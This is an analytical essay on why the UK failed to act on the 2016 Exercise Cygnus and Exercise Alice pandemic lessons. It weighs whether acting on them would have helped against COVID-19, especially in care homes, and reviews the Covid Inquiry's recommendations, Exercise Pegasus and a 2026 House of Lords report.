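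Yellowhammer was not the only interruption. Hargreaves counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 for which the Cabinet Office had moved resources from other work. A programme that needed two or three quiet years was always likely to lose staff. DHSC also chose how to use the staff it had. When officials restarted the pandemic work in November 2019, the department put adult social care at the top of a list of areas "not prioritised for the next 6 months", according to openDemocracy.

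### What ministers could have known

Matt Hancock replaced Hunt as Health Secretary in July 2018. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *27 June 2023* (2023) records his evidence that a briefing on his first day set out his responsibility for pandemic influenza, and that he immediately asked for more information on preparedness. He said he was reassured to learn about Cygnus and the board because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

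Four months later, the board stopped meeting. One of its chairs came from Hancock's department, and his predecessor had signed the April 2018 letter saying that preparedness was not yet acceptable. It is unclear how much officials told him unprompted, but he could have learned of the pause by asking when the board had last met. Dowden knew about it because officials briefed him several times in 2019 on the work they had set aside.

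Members of a DHSC pandemic board had already complained of the health secretary's "continuing lack of engagement" when Hunt held the post, according to a report from the hearings by NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. Sir Chris Wormald, the department's top civil servant, could not recall raising this with Hunt. Hunt knew about the subject, having chaired a ministerial meeting at Cygnus and spoken about its lessons in February 2017. But under both health secretaries, it seems that nobody checked on progress between major events.

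Hallett treats the turnover of ministers and officials as part of a wider loss of institutional memory. That explanation is plausible for Hancock and for the Department of Health, which had a new interim director in charge of preparedness by August 2017. It explains less about the board, because Hammond, one of the two people in charge of the follow-up, ran her unit from August 2016 to August 2020. She had been there for the exercise and remembered it well.

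### A board without much power

Bureaucracy is a better explanation. Hallett describes a system so complicated that it was unclear who was responsible for what, in which officials produced plans and guidance instead of working arrangements, and reports on exercises "became an end in themselves". The same weaknesses had come up in exercises since 2003.

Officials could not finish the overview of who does what until all four nations had agreed a new pandemic strategy, and they would not finish the strategy until every part of the board's programme was complete. A delay in social care could therefore hold up documents that had little to do with social care. In Wales, officials seem to have decided to do nothing until the UK board had updated the strategy.

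The board also had no authority over the departments whose work it needed. Its terms left each department responsible for its own sector, and the ministers' committee received updates but did not formally check them. Hammond recalls that the board discussed several times how to release emergency money quickly in a pandemic. The Treasury was sympathetic and gave general assurances, but never set up a mechanism. She also thought that the Department for Education had very little capacity for pandemic planning, and that her unit should have pressed it harder. HHS had much the same lack of authority over other departments in Crimson Contagion.

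Research on disasters helps explain why officials can keep producing documents under these conditions. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), the political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that reports on lessons often serve to show that somebody has responded to a disaster, whether or not anyone has learned from it. He borrowed the term "fantasy documents" from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who used it for plans that reassure people about disasters nobody could really control.

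This idea fits the later paperwork better than the Cygnus report, which was blunt about the country's weaknesses and could not have reassured the public because officials kept it from them. Officials later marked hospital triage as complete because a briefing paper existed, although hospitals still had no instructions. A busy minister who read only the word "complete" would have been misled, but I would not call this deliberate deception, since the compilers described the missing guidance in the same table.

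### Who did not see the report

The government did not originally intend to publish the Cygnus report. *The Guardian* printed a leaked copy in May 2020, and Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, took legal action to force its release. The Department of Health and Social Care published a redacted version that October.

Public Health England put every local resilience forum on the report's distribution list and planned to post the report on ResilienceDirect, a restricted website for people who work in emergency planning. But the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only through legal proceedings that another body brought in 2020. Hallett adds that the Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers also had no chance to learn from the report or respond to it.

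Care providers had the most to gain from reading the Cygnus report. They would have learned how heavily hospitals were relying on them for reverse triage. They could also have supplied some of the missing figures on social care places, since they ran many of those places.

Hallett calls the lack of openness only "a possible cause" of inaction, and this caution seems right. In the United States, GAO published its recommendations on preparedness, but three of them stayed open for more than a decade. Publishing the Cygnus report would have let care companies and councils ask what the government expected of them while DHSC was putting their part of the work aside, but it would not have given the board more staff or more power over departments.

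## Would acting on the lessons have helped against COVID-19?

Hallett concludes that the UK would have been "far better prepared" for COVID-19 if its governments had acted on the lessons of past exercises. This conclusion covers past exercises in general, not only Cygnus, and assumes that the new system of exercises Hallett proposes had already been running in 2019. It therefore doesn't establish how much the 22 Cygnus lessons would have helped on their own.

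There are two main reasons to doubt that acting on the lessons would have helped. First, Cygnus started in week seven of an imagined influenza pandemic, so it could not show anyone how to stop a new virus from spreading. Second, no plan could have found spare beds and carers in services that were already full in a normal winter.

### Lessons that applied to any pandemic

Much of what Cygnus tested applies to any severe respiratory pandemic, not only influenza, because any such pandemic would fill hospitals, keep carers off work and use up protective equipment. The best evidence that influenza planning could be reused for COVID-19 is the draft influenza bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

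The work on rationing hospital treatment would also have been relevant. The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) quotes Hallett as saying that "there was clearly overwhelm" and that hospitals could not admit some patients to intensive care. Politicians including Matt Hancock had refused to use the word "overwhelm", which they took to mean total collapse. Finished guidance on population-based triage would have given doctors agreed rules for a shortage that the government had rehearsed three years earlier, though it would not have added any beds.

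The problem with protective equipment was partly distribution. Sir Chris Wormald, DHSC's top civil servant, told the inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out, but that some places ran short and staff there had to use the wrong equipment. Hancock said it was difficult to get supplies out of the stockpiles quickly. Cygnet had raised the question of which care providers could draw on those stockpiles. Settling that question and testing the deliveries would have helped against any virus that spread through the air.

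### What the exercises left out

The criticism of Cygnus's design is also well founded. Hallett found that none of the four nations had ever rehearsed a pandemic-scale outbreak of a newly emerging disease, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Clare Bambra and Sir Michael Marmot, the inquiry's experts on health inequalities, examined material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

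But officials had received advice on stopping transmission long before Cygnus. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the first British case of SARS, another coronavirus disease, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at the border and the need for a care homes strategy. Exercise Goliath, held in Northern Ireland that December, found that planners should talk more about preventing the initial spread, not only about its consequences.

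Cygnus also prompted ministers to ask some of the right questions. At their February 2017 meeting, they agreed that the government should consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow an epidemic. They also wanted planners to work through pandemics with different characteristics, and officials to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of its work plan that April. Although the exercise was too narrow, if the board had done what ministers wanted, it would have begun studying something like a lockdown three years before the country needed one.

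### Exercise Alice

The government had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak eight months before Cygnus. Exercise Alice, a one-day tabletop exercise in London in February 2016, was about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills a large share of the people known to have caught it. About 40 officials took part, mostly from the Department of Health, Public Health England and NHS England. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts.

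Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people and checked temperatures at the border. They debated whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether to put people in hotels. They thought the pragmatic answer was to ask contacts to stay at home and have health specialists offer to speak to them daily.

The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan for expanding testing capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions but never did. Wormald said that some had been partly carried out, but officials completed neither the South Korean paper nor the work on quarantine. The department had also put a separate project on quarantine in East Asia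 on hold to save staff time.

The South Korean paper might have shown how small the British scenario was. South Korea had 186 confirmed cases, so the comparison is roughly

17,000 ÷ 186 = 91 people quarantined per case in South Korea,

650 ÷ 50 = 13 contacts per case in Exercise Alice.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because South Korea may have counted contacts more broadly. But at the South Korean rate, even Alice's 50 cases would have meant quarantining more than 4,500 people.

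Public Health England was not planning for anything like that. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that "large scale" meant a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease, and that nobody had taken steps to expand laboratory capacity. England's four specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds between them.

Alice therefore weakens the claim that Britain failed because it had thought only about influenza. Officials had considered a coronavirus and listed sensible ways to prepare for one. But completing the 12 actions would not have given Britain the spare hospital beds, isolation rooms and network of public and private laboratories that South Korea built up after MERS. British officials would have had a paper describing these measures, but the measures would still have needed funding. DHSC's own review in September 2020 said only that understanding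 the Asian response earlier "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier".

Even a few weeks' head start on testing would have been valuable in March 2020. Local planners might have used the findings too. Mark Lloyd of the Local Government Association said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed its local planning, but the association did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. (The government had released a partly redacted report a year earlier.)

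According to Hallett, nobody at DHSC or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease capable of causing a pandemic. In spring 2020 the country needed somewhere to isolate people who might be infected and to care for patients leaving hospital. Participants had discussed using hotels for the first purpose at Alice and for the second at Cygnus.

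### Hospital discharges to care homes

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* on 20 October 2026, ten years to the day after Cygnus ended. Hallett said the care sector had appeared to be "something of an afterthought", according to Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)*. More than 43,000 people died with COVID-19 in UK care homes between March 2020 and July 2022. Hancock had claimed in May 2020 that the government put a "protective ring" around the homes from the start. The inquiry rejected this and found no such protection until mid-April, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

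In a summary of the report, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) notes that English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020. Many left untested because there were too few tests. The discharges closely resembled the reverse triage that local responders had questioned at Cygnus.

The inquiry accepts that hospitals needed the beds. According to Yates's summary, its main criticism is that England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not at first advise care homes to isolate everyone arriving from hospital, although by mid-March there was enough evidence that people without symptoms might spread the virus. Scotland gave this advice earlier. Governments also did not know which homes could isolate people safely and had no other places ready. Some managers felt unable to refuse new residents.

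The High Court had reached a similar conclusion in April 2022, in a case brought by two women whose fathers had died in care homes. It ruled the government's discharge policy unlawful because ministers had failed to consider the risk to residents from infected people without symptoms. The judges thought the government should have advised homes to keep new arrivals apart from other residents for up to 14 days where practicable. They rejected the women's human rights claims.

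Finishing the Cygnus work would have helped with the missing information, because Lesson 18 asked for a way of assessing social care capacity. Lesson 19 proposed places in hotels and reopened facilities, which could have housed people while they waited to find out whether they were infected. But the Cygnus lessons did not mention keeping infection out of care homes, so a capacity survey based on them might have counted beds without recording which ones were in single rooms. Another recommendation was a protocol for discharging patients rapidly. If officials had finished only that, hospitals might have sent untested patients to care homes even faster.

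### How many outbreaks did the discharges cause?

Bereaved families see the discharges as a choice to sacrifice care homes for hospitals. Their lawyers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that hospitals had discharged "untested and infectious patients" into homes full of people at the greatest risk.

The evidence on how many outbreaks began this way is poor. In 2021, Public Health England linked only 1.6% of care home outbreaks in England to people who had caught the virus in hospital. But its method relied on positive tests, and hospitals tested few of the patients they discharged in the weeks that matter most, so the true share was probably higher. Public Health Scotland found no statistically significant link between discharges and outbreaks after adjusting for the size of the homes, but could not rule out a small effect.

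Staff and visitors also brought the virus into care homes. Discharges were probably not the main route into most homes, but with 25,000 in a month, even a small risk from each could have led to many outbreaks. If staff brought in more infections than discharged patients did, then the neglected question from Cygnet about who would supply private care homes with protective equipment may have mattered more than anything Cygnus found about discharges.

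### Services that were already full

The objection about capacity is strongest for staffing. Dame Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, told the inquiry that the NHS had been known for more than a decade to "run hot", meaning at full capacity, every winter. Hospitals entered the pandemic with few beds and many unfilled jobs, and social care had similar shortages. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer thought its health service was less resilient in 2020 than in 2009.

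Three years was also too short to fix much of this. A British nursing degree takes three years, so students recruited in autumn 2017 because of Cygnus would have qualified in summer 2020, after the first wave. Contracts with hotels would have provided rooms but few staff. Hallett accepts that funding limited what hospitals and public health services could do in an emergency, and calls the level of funding a matter for elected politicians.

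A later Nuffield Trust essay also supports this objection. It argues that another pandemic would expose the same lack of resilience in social care, according to the summary in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Better prepared perhaps, but no more resilient* (2026). If so, better plans since 2020 have not solved the underlying problem.

However, some of the worst failures in care homes did not come from a shortage of beds or carers. Advising homes to isolate new arrivals would have cost the government almost nothing, even if some homes could not have followed the advice. Finding out which homes could isolate people would have required a survey. Planning is also more valuable in one respect when services are full, because a hospital with no spare capacity has to move patients sooner and has less time to work out where they can safely go.

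Acting on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus alone would probably have helped moderately, mostly through better information, clearer rules and faster delivery of equipment. Acting on those of Exercise Alice and on the ministers' requests as well might have helped considerably more, because preventing infections relieves both hospitals and care homes, but Britain would still have had too few nurses.

### The inquiry's remedies

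Hallett made two recommendations about exercises in July 2024. Recommendation 6 is for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years. The exercise should involve a broad range of organisations and consider how to help vulnerable people. Hallett also wants outside experts to challenge the planning. These changes would correct most of the faults in Cygnus's design.

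The three-year interval may be harder to keep to. The next exercise after Cygnus would have fallen in October 2019, when the government was preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit at the end of the month. Officials had already postponed Cygnus once because of Ebola, and would have been tempted to postpone the next exercise too.

Under Recommendation 7, each government should publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should set out who will do what. Each government should also put these documents in a shared online archive.

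| | Due under Recommendation 7 | What happened after Cygnus |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 20 January 2017 | Finished July 2017, officially published October 2020 |
| Action plan | 20 April 2017 | Outline work plan written April 2017, not published at the time |

The first deadline would have made a real difference, because ministers could have read the blunt verdict on the country's plans before they met in February 2017, and care companies could have read it too. The second would have changed less, because officials produced a work plan in about six months anyway and then failed to complete the work. Recommendation 7 sets no deadline for finishing it. Hallett separately proposes that governments report to their legislatures on progress at least every three years, but after Cygnus the first such report might not have appeared until late 2019.

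### Exercise Pegasus and the House of Lords

The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations in January 2025. It promised a large national exercise every year for four years, starting with a pandemic exercise in 2025, and said each would lead to a report with recommendations. The pandemic exercise, Pegasus, was in the same top tier of national exercises as Cygnus and took place nine years after it.

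Pegasus took place between September and November 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), updated that July, DHSC planned to use interim findings from the exercise in a new pandemic strategy, due the same autumn. The department was also writing a response plan for respiratory diseases, which it would then adapt for diseases that spread in other ways. Planning by route of transmission is a clear improvement on planning for influenza. Using early findings in the strategy is also sensible, provided the strategy does not have to wait for the exercise, as much of the Cygnus work waited for other documents.

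Counted from November 2025, Hallett's timetable required the government to publish a report by the end of February 2026 and produce an action plan by the end of May. It is unclear whether the government met either deadline. Because the deadlines run from the end of an exercise, a government can also delay them by adding another stage to the exercise.

A more useful change is that the Cabinet Office now jointly leads planning for the gravest risks and can take problems to a single committee of ministers. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board also had joint chairs, but the new arrangement gives the Cabinet Office a written role in checking other departments' preparations. Hallett wanted the government to stop leaving the lead on such emergencies to individual departments, but ministers declined to go that far.

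The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, says the government appears complacent and calls the country "underprepared". The committee treats exercises and stress tests, along with training and volunteering, as a task for the whole of society. Its inquiry included a simulated emergency.

The committee criticised most plans for dealing with one crisis at a time, when several could happen at once or trigger one another. That criticism applies to Cygnus, which did not test how the country would manage a pandemic while preparing for another emergency. The committee also found that there were dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected, and that businesses were left "on the fringes" of the system, as private care companies were in 2016.
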